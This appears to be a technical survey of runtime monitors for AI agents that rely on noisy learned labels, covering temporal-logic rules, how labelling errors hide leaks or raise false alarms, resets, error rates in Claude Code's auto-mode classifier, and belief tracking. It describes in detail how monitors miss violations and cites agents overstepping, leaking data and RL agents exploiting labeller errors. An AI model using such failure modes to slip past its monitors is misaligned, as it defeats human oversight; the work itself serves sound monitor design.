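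Some propositions have both polarities. Take the rule that an outside message must be encrypted if and only if it contains private data:

G(send → (private ↔ encrypted)).

Suppose a rule requires messages to be encrypted if and only if they are private. If the classifier wrongly labels an unencrypted message "private", the monitor raises a false alarm. The same error on an encrypted message hides a violation. The designer can split the rule into "private messages must be encrypted" and "encrypted messages must be private". "Private" occurs negatively in the first rule and positively in the second, so wrongly applying the label can cause false alarms only under the first, and wrongly withholding it can cause them only under the second.

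### How long an error lasts

Suppose that after the email to Northgate, the assistant sends two more leaking emails, at steps 9 and 14, still without consent. If the labeller misses only the leak at step 6, the monitor raises the alarm at step 9, three steps late. If the labeller instead wrongly labels step 5 as consent, the monitor raises no alarm for any of the three emails, even if every "leak" label is right.

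Havelund and Roşu's monitor keeps a bit for O consent, and once that bit is 1, nothing can set it back to 0. The monitor keeps no such bit for "leak", which the rule checks only at the current step.

Designers can choose operators with shorter memories, such as "since". The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") holds if ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after it. Kekatos and colleagues used "since" in a building-control rule that allows a setpoint above 28 only during maintenance. The permission is written as (¬maintenance_off) S maintenance_on, so it ends when maintenance does. A consent rule could have the same form, so that permission ends when the user withdraws consent.

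The table shows how long one wrong label for p can affect the verdict in each case. The row for "always" applies to a monitor that never revises a final verdict.

| Formula | p wrongly labelled true | p wrongly labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Gp | one step | the rest of the run |
| Fp | the rest of the run | until the labeller next recognises p |
| Op | the rest of the run | until the labeller next recognises p |
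| φ S p | until φ next fails | until the labeller next recognises p or φ fails |
| O[0,24] p | 24 hours | at most 24 hours |

A single wrong "false" for p makes the verdict on Gp ("always p") permanently false, and a single wrong "true" makes the verdict on Fp ("eventually p") permanently true. Nesting the operators can make the effect temporary. In G(invoice → F paid), wrongly labelling "paid" as true clears every outstanding invoice, but the next invoice creates a new obligation for the monitor to track. The monitor still misses the unpaid invoice if no further invoice arrives, or if the next payment covers only the newer one.

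The time limit in O[0,24] makes consent expire after 24 hours, with no further event needed. In the log that Kekatos and colleagues wrote for MonPoly, the export at hour 48 is a violation because the only consent so far is 48 hours old. If a labeller had falsely reported consent at hour 30, the export would have passed because that consent would have appeared to be 18 hours old. The false consent would have had no effect after hour 54. Real consent expires just as quickly, so the agent has to ask its user again every day.

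Using "since" limits how long a false consent label affects the verdict only if the monitor detects the event that ends consent. If a learned classifier also judges "the user withdraws consent", a missed withdrawal keeps the permission in force, and a false withdrawal cancels real consent until the user gives it again. A maintenance switch that code can read avoids this problem because it needs no classifier.

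The keyword mistakes that Kekatos and colleagues found in their own monitor show the effect of memory on real data. The agents made 595 calls to the Slack tools that "ack" wrongly marked as approvals, and each of these false approvals switched off every later check in its run. Kekatos and colleagues removed the false approvals first and then the false payments, which were really read-only lookups:

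| Stage | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original keywords | 61.6% | 31.7% |
| After removing false approvals | 70.2% | 32.5% |
| After also removing false payments | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The rates changed in the directions that polarity predicts. Because "approval" is positive, false approvals hid violations, and removing them raised both rates. False payments triggered extra alarms because "payment" is negative, and removing them lowered both rates, though detection barely fell. Most of the violations hidden by false approvals were in the Slack tasks, where removing those errors raised detection from 40.3% to 63.9%.

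### What a reset repairs and what it forgets

A wrong label can also have a lasting effect by triggering a final verdict. If the classifier wrongly reports a leak, the example's automaton stays in "violated", and a real leak ten steps later raises no new alarm. Alamdari and colleagues built the reset variant of TRAC because a noisy label could otherwise determine a rule's verdict for the rest of the run. This variant reports "violated" or "satisfied" as usual, then restores the original formula and empties the witness before reading the next step.

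Resetting the monitor works well after a false leak. In the example, the monitor can report "violated" only if it has detected no consent, so its formula just before the alarm is still R, that is, ¬(send ∧ leak) W consent. The reset restores R, the formula it would have had without the error.

A reset after "satisfied" does more harm. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks consent as true at step 5. R becomes true, the monitor reports "satisfied", and the reset restores R. At step 6, send and leak are true and consent is false, so the monitor reports "violated" and catches the leak despite the earlier error. But if the consent at step 5 was real, the labels are the same, so the monitor still reports "violated" at step 6, even though the manager agreed to the email. In effect, the reset makes the rule stricter, so that consent counts only if it comes at the same step as the leak. A designer could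 reset only after "violated", so that real consent still counts at later steps, but then consent labelled in error would again count for the rest of the run.

Resetting after "violated" can lose history as well. Twelve of the 27 rules in IPC-Trucks, the delivery simulation, say that a particular package should be loaded at most once. One way to write such a rule is

G(load → X G ¬load).

If the agent loads the package four times, the second, third and fourth loads all break the rule. With perfect labels, the reset monitor reports a violation at the second load, clears its record of earlier loads, counts the third load as the first, and reports another violation at the fourth. If the labeller misses the first load, the monitor reports a violation only at the third, so one wrong label changes the verdict at the second, third and fourth loads. The audit experiment took its reference verdicts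 from the same reset variant running on perfect labels, so its F1 scores would not reflect that monitor's failure to report the third load.

### Traces with corrupted, lost or reordered steps

Researchers studied faulty traces before anyone monitored language-model agents, because spacecraft and drones send their data over unreliable links. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, describe such faults as mutations, small changes to a finite trace. An earlier paper, *Monitorability Over Unreliable Channels*, had already examined how different mutations affect monitoring. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, put the theory into a logic called EDMon and corrected several of its results. If u and v are stretches of a trace and x and y are single steps, each a set of propositions, the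 four basic mutations are:

- corruption, which turns uxv into uyv;
- loss, which turns uxv into uv;
- reordering, which turns uxyv into uyxv;
- stuttering, which turns uxv into uxxv.

A labelling error is a corruption in which x and y differ in one or more propositions. The other three kinds of corruption can also happen to an agent's trace, for example when a logging service drops a record, two tool calls run in parallel, or the software records a retried call twice.

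A property is immune to a mutation if the mutation never changes the monitor's verdict, whatever the trace. Immunity is strict, so Kauffman and colleagues also define a weaker requirement for a single verdict. A verdict is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor gives it for the mutated trace, it is also correct for the original trace. Ferguson and colleagues prove that a property is immune exactly when all three of its verdicts are trustworthy.

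Stuttering doesn't change the example rule's verdict, because a consent or a leaking email has the same effect when it is recorded twice in a row. Reordering can change the verdict: if the assistant emails Northgate before asking for consent, swapping the two steps makes the leak look permitted. Loss can change it too, since losing the step with the only consent causes a false alarm and losing the step with the email causes a miss.

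Losing steps from a trace doesn't always change the verdict. Before running MonPoly on the STAC attacks, Kekatos and colleagues deleted every step that was neither a risky action nor an approval. This was harmless because their rule depends only on whether an approval came earlier in the same attack, not on how many irrelevant steps came in between. Deleting steps could change the verdict for the TextWorld rule that allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within four steps, because it would move the deadline.

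#### One corrupted label

One reversed label is enough to show that the example rule is not immune to corruption. The correct verdict on the six-step trace is "violated", and a false consent at step 5 changes it to "satisfied". None of the three verdicts is trustworthy either:

- "Violated" may come from a false leak.
- "Satisfied" may come from a false consent.
- "Undecided" may come from a missed leak.

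Rewriting the rule can't fix this. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if a property is immune to corruption, its monitor gives the same verdict on every trace. Their logic has an operator D, where DA means that A is true however the trace continues. The verdict "satisfied" is therefore DA, and "violated" is D¬A. Another operator, [cor], means "after any single corruption". A is immune to corruption if these two formulas always hold:

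DA → [cor]DA and D¬A → [cor]D¬A.

If one corruption never changes the verdict, a series of corruptions doesn't change it either. A long enough series can turn any trace into any other trace of the same length, so all traces of that length have the same verdict. If that verdict is ever "satisfied", every infinite trace satisfies the formula, and the monitor could have reported "satisfied" before the first step. The same goes for "violated". The only other possibility is that the verdict is always "undecided", as it is for G(invoice → F paid), which is immune to corruption only because its monitor never reports "satisfied" or "violated".

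The same argument applies even if code always labels "send" correctly and only the learned labels, "leak" and "consent", can be wrong. If reversing one learned label never changes the verdict, reversing any number of them doesn't either, so the verdict depends only on structural labels such as "send".

Trustworthiness is more useful when the designer knows which way the labeller errs. If the labeller only misses leaks and invents consents, "violated" is trustworthy, for the reason given under polarity. If it only invents leaks and misses consents, "satisfied" is trustworthy. "Undecided" is not strictly trustworthy in that case, because the correct verdict may be "satisfied". But the correct verdict can't be "violated", so if the monitor hasn't reported a violation, none has occurred.

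A verdict that a monitor never gives is trustworthy but useless. Ferguson and colleagues point out that "satisfied" is such a verdict for Gp, so it is trustworthy under every mutation. They use this example to correct a theorem of Kauffman and colleagues, which stated that "satisfied" is trustworthy under loss of steps exactly when adding steps to a trace that satisfies the property can never break it. Adding a step without p breaks Gp, yet "satisfied" is still trustworthy for Gp. Only one direction of the theorem therefore holds: if adding steps can never break the property, "satisfied" is trustworthy.

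#### Allowing for a fixed number of errors

Immunity and trustworthiness don't depend on the number of errors. Kauffman and colleagues first showed that if a verdict is trustworthy under one mutation, it is trustworthy under any number of mutations of the same kind. A designer who assumes a limit on the number of errors needs a different approach, and Ferguson and colleagues provide one for rules that count events. If at most l steps of the trace are corrupted, the monitor must require k + l reports of an event to guarantee that it happened at least k times. They also prove that no weaker condition on the reported trace gives the same guarantee.

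In the example, the monitor could require consent at two different steps before any leaking message. If at most one step has wrong labels, at least one of the two consents is real. However, the monitor would raise a false alarm whenever the manager consents only once, so the assistant would have to ask twice.

The same reasoning applies to missed events. If the labeller reports no leaks and mislabels at most one step, the run contains at most one real leak, so a rule that forbids even one may still have been broken.

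Both results depend on knowing the limit l, and no labeller comes with one. A fixed l becomes harder to justify as the run gets longer. If a model mislabels "fine, go on" once, it will probably mislabel the same words when the manager repeats them, so asking twice in the same way may add little protection.

### How mistyped tools changed detection

Kekatos and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on correct labels. They used keywords to sort tools into five classes of risky action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring a device. To check the keywords, they labelled 54 tool names by hand, without looking at which attacks the monitor had detected. The keywords assigned 30 classes, of which 27 were right (a precision of 0.90), and missed five of the 32 correct ones (a recall of 0.84). The keywords did worst on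 tools that send data out, missing two of six.

They then reran the monitor with three other sets of labels. The corrected set uses the hand labels for the 54 tools. The expanded set adds the classes that the keywords missed but keeps the ones they assigned wrongly. If the keywords gave a tool more than one risky class, the conservative set removes all of them.

| Labels | AgentDojo attacks detected | Harmless AgentDojo runs flagged | STAC attacks detected |
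|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Corrected | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Expanded | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Conservative | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

The corrected and expanded sets give identical results, so the three wrongly assigned classes made no difference on these traces. The whole increase of nearly ten percentage points in AgentDojo detection came from restoring missing classes. A few labels can have a large effect because an error in a tool's label recurs every time an agent calls that tool.

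Correcting the labels also raised the number of harmless runs flagged from 36 to 54 out of 123. In most of these, the agent did break the rule by taking a risky action without approval, but the user had asked for that action and nothing bad happened. More accurate labels can't prevent these flags, because the problem is the rule, or a benchmark that gives the user no chance to approve anything. A team that judged its labeller only by how rarely the monitor flagged harmless runs would have preferred the less accurate keywords.

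The range from 69.0% to 79.9% does not estimate how a learned labeller would affect detection, because the keywords and the people who labelled the 54 tools by hand only had to classify tool names, which is far easier than judging the meaning of an email. All four sets also used the same approval labels, so the test varied only labels that affect a single step. The study measured the effect of a remembered error only once, by accident, when a three-letter keyword hid nearly a quarter of the successful Slack attacks.

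## How error rates add up over a long run

Polarity determines which way a wrong label can push the verdict. How often runs end with a wrong verdict also depends on the labeller's error rate per step and the number of steps where an error would change the verdict.

### False alarms

Take a run in which the assistant sends n harmless messages outside the company and nobody consents to anything. Under the example rule, a single false leak among them causes a false alarm. If the labeller makes that mistake on each message with probability a, and the mistakes are independent, it labels all n messages correctly with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The probability of a false alarm somewhere in the run is therefore

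f = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Error rate per message (a) | 10 messages | 50 messages | 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |

Solving for a gives a = 1 − (1 − f)^(1/n), the highest error rate a designer can accept. If false alarms are to stay within 5% of runs, the labeller can mislabel at most 0.1% of messages when a run has 50 messages, and about 0.026% when it has 200.

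False alarms add up across rules as they do across messages. If a monitor checked 20 rules at once and each independently caused a false alarm in 1% of runs, about 18% of runs would have at least one.

The same effect appears wherever one flagged step is enough to fail the whole record. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models look for mistakes in solutions to physics problems. In one condition, the models saw a solution one step at a time, and a flag on any step counted against the whole solution. Yeadon and colleagues reported that condition separately, partly because its false positives accumulate with the length of the solution.

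The 0.4% row in the table is a measured rate. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier allows or blocks tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. If errors are independent, a session with 50 such calls has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, right or wrong. At 0.4% per call, independent errors alone would produce that figure after 26 calls. Gusto's sessions may be short, the classifier may have improved, or the wrong blocks may cluster in a few sessions, but the published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

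### Misses

To catch a leak, the labeller has to recognise it and must not have reported consent earlier in the run. Suppose it misses 10% of leaks and wrongly finds consent in 2% of user messages, and the user has sent ten messages before the leak, none of them real consent. If the errors are independent, the monitor catches the leak with probability 0.9 × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.735, so it misses 26.5% of such violations. With a miss rate b for leaks, a false-consent rate c and m earlier user messages, the formula is

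P(miss) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)ᵐ.

The 2% false-consent rate causes more missed violations than the 10% missed-leak rate, because a false consent can occur at any of the ten user messages. Halving the missed-leak rate would lower the share of violations missed from 26.5% to 22.4%, while halving the false-consent rate would lower it to 18.6%. At the original error rates, the monitor would miss 67% of violations after 50 user messages.

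Both formulas assume that error rates stay constant as the run gets longer, which is true of some systems but not others. *StepShield* (2026) tests how early a detector flags that an agent has gone wrong. A language-model judge's score fell from 0.71 on records of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on records of 15 to 20. Showing the judge more of the record helped only up to a point, with scores of 0.52 for the current step alone, 0.59 with the five preceding steps and 0.55 with all of them. In a separate test, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the rate didn't change with the length of the session. The paid testers who reviewed the same commands blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

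### Errors that occur together

Suppose an assistant sends three leaking messages and the labeller misses each with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the labeller misses all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If they are fully correlated, so that it either catches all three or misses all three, that probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher.

Correlation can also help, as the other two errors in the example show:

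| Event | Independent errors | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false leak in 50 harmless messages (a = 1%) | 39.5% | 1% |
| At least one false consent in ten user messages (c = 2%) | 18.3% | 2% |
| All three leaks missed (b = 10%) | 0.1% | 10% |

Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors. A labeller with a = 1% averages 0.5 false leaks per 50-message run, but with full correlation it makes 50 in one run out of a hundred and none in the others. A team that tests such a labeller on 30 runs will probably see no false leaks.

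However the errors are correlated, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is no smaller than the largest of their individual probabilities and no larger than their sum. In the example with ten user messages, the monitor therefore misses between 10% and 30% of violations.

A single model reading similar text is likely to make correlated errors because it applies the same weights and definition every time. If it doesn't connect "a hard course of treatment" with illness in the first email to Northgate, it probably won't in the second. An assistant writing several emails about one cancelled meeting is also likely to reuse phrases. If the model's prompt includes the history of the run, one ambiguous passage can affect every later label.

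Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the extreme case, in which a model judges exactly the same text again. They asked seven open-weight models, ten times per item, whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. Among items with the same correct label, the correlation ρ between two judgements of one item lay between 0.50 and 0.93 on the balanced half of the benchmark. A standard formula converts r correlated judgements into an equivalent number of independent ones:

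r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

By this measure, ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repetitions would barely help, since the value cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Zhang and Martinez model this correlation by giving each item its own error probability, drawn from a beta distribution. The same model can describe three leaks in one run. With an average miss rate of 10% and ρ = 0.5, the labeller misses all three with probability 0.1 × (1.1/2) × (2.1/3) = 3.9%. The fractions are the chances of missing the second leak after missing the first, and the third after missing both. Three different emails should be less correlated than three readings of one email, so ρ = 0.5 may be too high. But even ρ = 0.1 gives 0.5%, five times the probability if the misses were independent.

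### Reward machines with noisy propositions

The most direct experiments on automata with unreliable labels come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A reward machine is an automaton that reads propositions, as a monitor does, and outputs rewards as it moves between states. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that can only guess which propositions are true.

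Their running example is a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. It gives one square a 0.3 probability of containing gold. If it digs there twice and treats the results as independent, its estimate of the probability that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that square yields gold or none does. A monitor that combined scores for "consent" this way would make the same mistake. If the manager wrote "fine, go on" five times and each reply scored 0.3, the monitor would calculate a 0.83 probability of consent.

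Li and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the automaton's state:

- "Naive" turns each guess into a yes-or-no label and runs the automaton on the labels, like the monitors described so far.
- "Independent belief updating" keeps a probability for each automaton state and treats the guesses at different steps as independent.
- "Temporal dependency modelling" uses a model that predicts the automaton's state from the whole history, so it can learn which guesses belong together.

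The tests of these methods covered the mining task, two grid worlds seen through images and a simulated robot car. Outside the mining task, neural networks trained on 2,000 labelled episodes per task supplied the guesses. The third method estimated the state most accurately in every task, and agents using it learned roughly as well as agents given the true labels.

Agents using the other two methods learned to rely on the labelling errors. In the mining task, "naive" agents often dug up pyrite at a square that they rated 0.6 and went straight to the depot, while agents with independent updating dug repeatedly in one square. In a driving task, the agent could see only forwards, and "naive" agents often reversed through a red light because the labeller had no view of its colour and rated it as more likely not red. In a cleaning task, agents with independent updating often waited in the hall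 and never entered the kitchen. An earlier paper, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), explains the arithmetic. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being already done, and after t steps of waiting the estimated probability that it is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which approaches certainty although nothing has changed.

These agents were rewarded according to the true labels during training, so they were not rewarded for deceiving the labeller. They learned the behaviour because the estimated state was their only guide to what they had achieved. The third method avoids the problem, but it needs a separate model for each automaton, trained on histories with the true states. Li and colleagues warn that rare transitions may hardly appear in the training data, and for a monitor the rare transition is usually the violation. Independent updating can use a general model such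 as GPT-4o without further training, and in the driving task GPT-4o's guesses were nearly as useful as those of the trained network.

In these experiments the automaton itself was correct. The method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also learns the automaton from noisy labels, giving priority to histories with little uncertainty, and relearns it when the estimated state suggests that the automaton is wrong. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten automata.

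### When violations are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if few runs break the rule. Let π be the share of runs that violate the rule, d the share of violations that the monitor catches, and f the share of other runs with a false alarm. Then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose one run in 1,000 violates the rule, every run has 50 outside messages, and the monitor catches 73.5% of violations, as in the example. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 contain a violation and the monitor catches about 74 of them. With a = 1%, it also raises false alarms in about 39,500 runs, so about 0.2% of alarms are real. With a = 0.1%, it raises about 4,900 false alarms, and about 1.5% of alarms are real. Catching every violation would raise these percentages only to 0.25% and 2%. For half of the alarms to be real at the 73.5% catch rate, the labeller could mislabel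 only one harmless message in 68,000.

Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. An earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's performance more than missed attacks do.

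Later detectors had the same difficulty. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, and a rare few reached one in 1,000. These are the two values of a used above. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a classifier for malicious commands produced far more false positives than expected on live data from many clients, and traces this to the base rate.

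Agent monitors may face a milder version of this problem if violations are more common than break-ins. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) also reports many alarms on safe runs in its benchmark results, but a benchmark's designers choose how many unsafe runs to include, so an operator needs to get the rate of unsafe runs from its own logs.

### What fewer false alarms cost

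A designer can reduce false alarms with a stricter threshold, a second check or fewer model calls. The table shows the effect of each on the example, assuming 50 outside messages, ten earlier user messages, one violation in 1,000 runs and independent errors. It also includes a second check on "consent", which reduces misses instead.

| Change | Runs with a false alarm | Violations missed | Alarms that are real |
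|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| Stricter threshold for "leak" (a = 0.1%, b = 30%) | 4.9% | 42.8% | 1.2% |
| Second check on every reported leak | 2.3% | 34.7% | 2.7% |
| No model call for 40 messages to trusted recipients | 9.6% | 30.1% | 0.7% |
| Second check on every reported consent | 39.5% | 11.8% | 0.2% |

The rates in the threshold row are invented, since the real trade-off depends on the labeller. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, the paper on the CRC monitor, show how to choose a threshold for whole runs. The designer collects N safe runs and picks the most sensitive threshold for which

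(N/(N + 1)) × f̂ + 1/(N + 1) ≤ ε,

where f̂ is the share of those runs with a false alarm and ε is the limit. With 200 safe runs and a limit of 5%, at most nine may have a false alarm. Because the method counts runs, it needs no assumption about how errors at different steps are related. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and only if later runs resemble the calibration runs. A threshold set on 50-message runs gives no guarantee for runs with 200.

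The limit on false alarms does not limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues monitored solutions to mathematics problems with a false-alarm limit of about 30%. Scores from a model trained to judge reasoning steps caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the generating model's own token probabilities caught about half. *E-valuator* (2025) combines the evidence from successive steps in a statistical test instead of applying one threshold to each score. In Schirmer and colleagues' mathematics experiments, this method caught more wrong solutions than a single threshold did, but much later in the text.

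For the second check on leaks, the table borrows measured rates from auto mode. The first stage of the classifier answers with a single token and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic reports that the second stage cut wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless calls. It also raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. With only 52 cases, the 17% could plausibly be anything from about 9% to 30%. If a₂ is the share of false flags that the second stage upholds and b₂ the share of correct flags that it drops, the combined rates are

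a × a₂ and b + (1 − b)b₂.

The figures for real calls give a₂ ≈ 5% and b₂ ≈ 11%.

Both stages use the same model and almost the same prompt, so the improvement must come from the reasoning. Asking the same question again would help much less. Zhang and Martinez simulated a labeller that wrongly accepts 15% of negative items and wrongly rejects 10% of positive ones. A majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy from 86% to 99.6% when the answers were independent. It raised accuracy to only 88.5% at a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and made no difference at ρ = 0.9. A different model may share some of the first one's errors.

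A second check on reported leaks can't recover a violation hidden by a false consent, because the monitor raises no alarm to check. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but mistook something the user had said for permission, such as "clean up the PR" for a forced overwrite of a shared branch. The last row of the table assumes a second check on consent that removes nine out of ten false consents. This check would also sometimes reject real consent and so cause false alarms.

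Making fewer model calls reduces errors only if those calls could have changed the verdict. Skipping the "leak" question for internal steps saves money but doesn't reduce errors, because the rule ignores those labels anyway. The row for trusted recipients assumes that code exempts 40 of the 50 messages and that 5% of leaks go to those recipients, so the monitor will always miss those leaks. Auto mode makes a similar trade by letting file reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Users can also add their own exemptions. By June 2026, Anthropic found that almost half of active command-line users had done so for shell commands, mostly with rules broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends those broad rules.

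An operator can also make each false alarm less disruptive. When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try another way, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of three given calls all being wrongly blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. The real chance is probably much higher, because an agent that retries a blocked call often submits something similar to the same classifier.

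## Monitors that carry uncertainty instead of yes-or-no labels

Suppose the labeller scores one message at 0.49 for "leak" and another at 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor receives "false" for both, so it treats a near miss the same as a harmless note. Four designs keep some of the information that thresholding discards.

| Design | What it receives for each proposition | What it reports |
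|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | a probability | a probability for each automaton state |
| Monitoring with "unknown" | true, false or unknown | a verdict if the unknowns can't change it |
| Subjective LTL | amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty | an opinion of the same form, then a verdict |
| Conformal prediction | a set of possible labels | a verdict with a limit on how often it is wrong |

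### A probability for each automaton state

Belief tracking keeps a probability for each automaton state, like the "independent belief updating" that Li and colleagues tested. Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), in *NeSyA*, do this with a neural network as the labeller and an automaton whose arrows carry logical formulas, such as "send and leak but not consent". If αₜ(q) is the probability of state q after step t, the update is

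αₜ₊₁(q) = Σ_q′ αₜ(q′) × P(q′ → q at step t+1).

The probability of an arrow is the sum of the probabilities of all label combinations that satisfy its formula. To get the probability of one combination, multiply together p for each proposition that is true in it and 1 − p for each that is false, where p is that proposition's score.

In the example, let c be the score for "consent" at a step and l the score for "leak". From "undecided", a share c of the probability moves to "satisfied". If the step sends an outside message, a share (1 − c)l moves to "violated". The rest stays where it is. Suppose the labeller scores "fine, go on" at 0.4 for consent, the email to Northgate at 0.62 for leak, and everything else at zero:

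| After step | undecided | satisfied | violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.228 | 0.4 | 0.372 |

A monitor with thresholds of 0.5 would report "violated" here. If the reply had scored 0.6 for consent, that monitor would have reported "satisfied" for the rest of the run, while belief tracking would still have given "violated" a probability of 24.8%. With belief tracking, the operator needs only one threshold, for the alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 10%, and the alarm goes off in both versions of the run.

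*Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (2023) applies the same idea to progression by assigning probabilities to the formulas that the original might have become. After step 5, such a monitor would assign probability 0.4 to "true" and 0.6 to the unchanged formula R.

### What the scores leave open

Belief tracking differs most from a threshold when no single step looks bad. Suppose the assistant sends three messages without consent and the labeller scores each at 0.3 for "leak". An ordinary monitor with a threshold of 0.5 reports nothing. The forward update lowers the probability of "undecided" from 1 to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.343, so the probability of a violation rises to 65.7%.

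That figure assumes that the messages are independent. If all three repeat one sentence about the treatment, either all of them leak or none does, and the chance stays at 30%. It could also be as high as 90%, if at most one of the three can be a leak. This might happen if the messages explain three different absences and only one of them was medical. Without any assumption about dependence, only the general limits remain, from the largest score to the sum of the scores:

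| Assumption | Three messages scored 0.3 | 50 messages scored 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Same content every time | 30% | 2% |
| Independent | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| None | 30% to 90% | 2% to 100% |

With an alarm threshold of 50%, the same scores trigger an alarm under independence but not if the content repeats. In the longer run, the bounds without assumptions are too wide to be useful.

Dependence between different propositions matters too. At step 6, there is a 0.62 probability that the email leaks and a 0.6 probability that nobody has consented. The forward update assumes these are independent and multiplies them to get 0.372. Without that assumption, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.22 (0.62 + 0.6 − 1) to 0.6.

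Manginas and colleagues prove that αₜ(q) equals the total probability of all label sequences that lead to q. They calculate each sequence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so the result is exact only if the labels are independent given the scores. Li and colleagues' mining robot, which dug the same square again and again, is an example of what can happen when the labels aren't independent.

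Small scores for "consent" cause a similar problem in the other direction. Suppose the user sends 200 messages about other matters and the labeller scores each 0.02 for consent. The update then leaves 0.98²⁰⁰ = 1.8% of the probability in "undecided", so even an unmistakable leak raises "violated" to only 1.8%. This would be correct if each message independently had a 2% chance of containing consent, but a score of 0.02 may only mean that the model rarely outputs anything closer to zero.

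### Training the labeller from verdicts

The update consists of sums and products, so a designer can train the labeller through it. In Manginas and colleagues' first experiment, the neural network was trained on sequences of noisy images, with only a yes-or-no label for each whole sequence. On three patterns and sequences of 10 to 30 images, average test accuracy was between 94% and 100%. A system that used fuzzy logic, which combines degrees of truth instead of probabilities, ranged from 98% down to 50%, which is no better than guessing because half of the sequences matched the pattern.

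The second experiment used surveillance video, in which the system had to recognise when two people were meeting or moving together. The best average F1 scores were 0.85 for NeSyA, 0.78 for a transformer with ten times as many parameters and 0.56 for an older type of network. There were only three test videos and scores varied widely between training runs, so the lead over the transformer may be due to chance. The reference labels also came from applying NeSyA's own automaton to the true activities.

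With this kind of training, reviewers could mark whole agent runs as compliant or not, which is less work than labelling every message. However, the training corrects only errors that change a verdict, so a network could learn poor definitions of "leak" and "consent" that happen to compensate for each other on the training runs.

### Filling in steps that nobody labelled

Belief tracking can also deal with steps that have no label at all. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, wanted to monitor software without recording every event, because recording slows the program down. They combine the monitor with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a system that moves between unseen states and emits a visible event in each. The monitor tracks a joint probability αₜ(i, m) that the system is in state i and the automaton in state m. When it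 sees an event e, the update is

αₜ₊₁(j, n) = Σ αₜ(i, m) × A(i, j) × bⱼ(e),

where A(i, j) is the probability that the system moves from i to j, bⱼ(e) is the probability that state j emits e, and the sum covers every i and every m that e takes to n. If the event is missing, the monitor also sums over all the events it might have been.

The test case was a simulated Mars rover, with the rule that every command must eventually succeed without failing first. In one of the paper's models, an instrument that has received a command next reports a result with probability 0.93, and that report is a success with probability 0.97. If the next event is missing, it was a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97 = 90.2% and a failure with probability 2.8%. In the remaining 7% of cases, no report came next.

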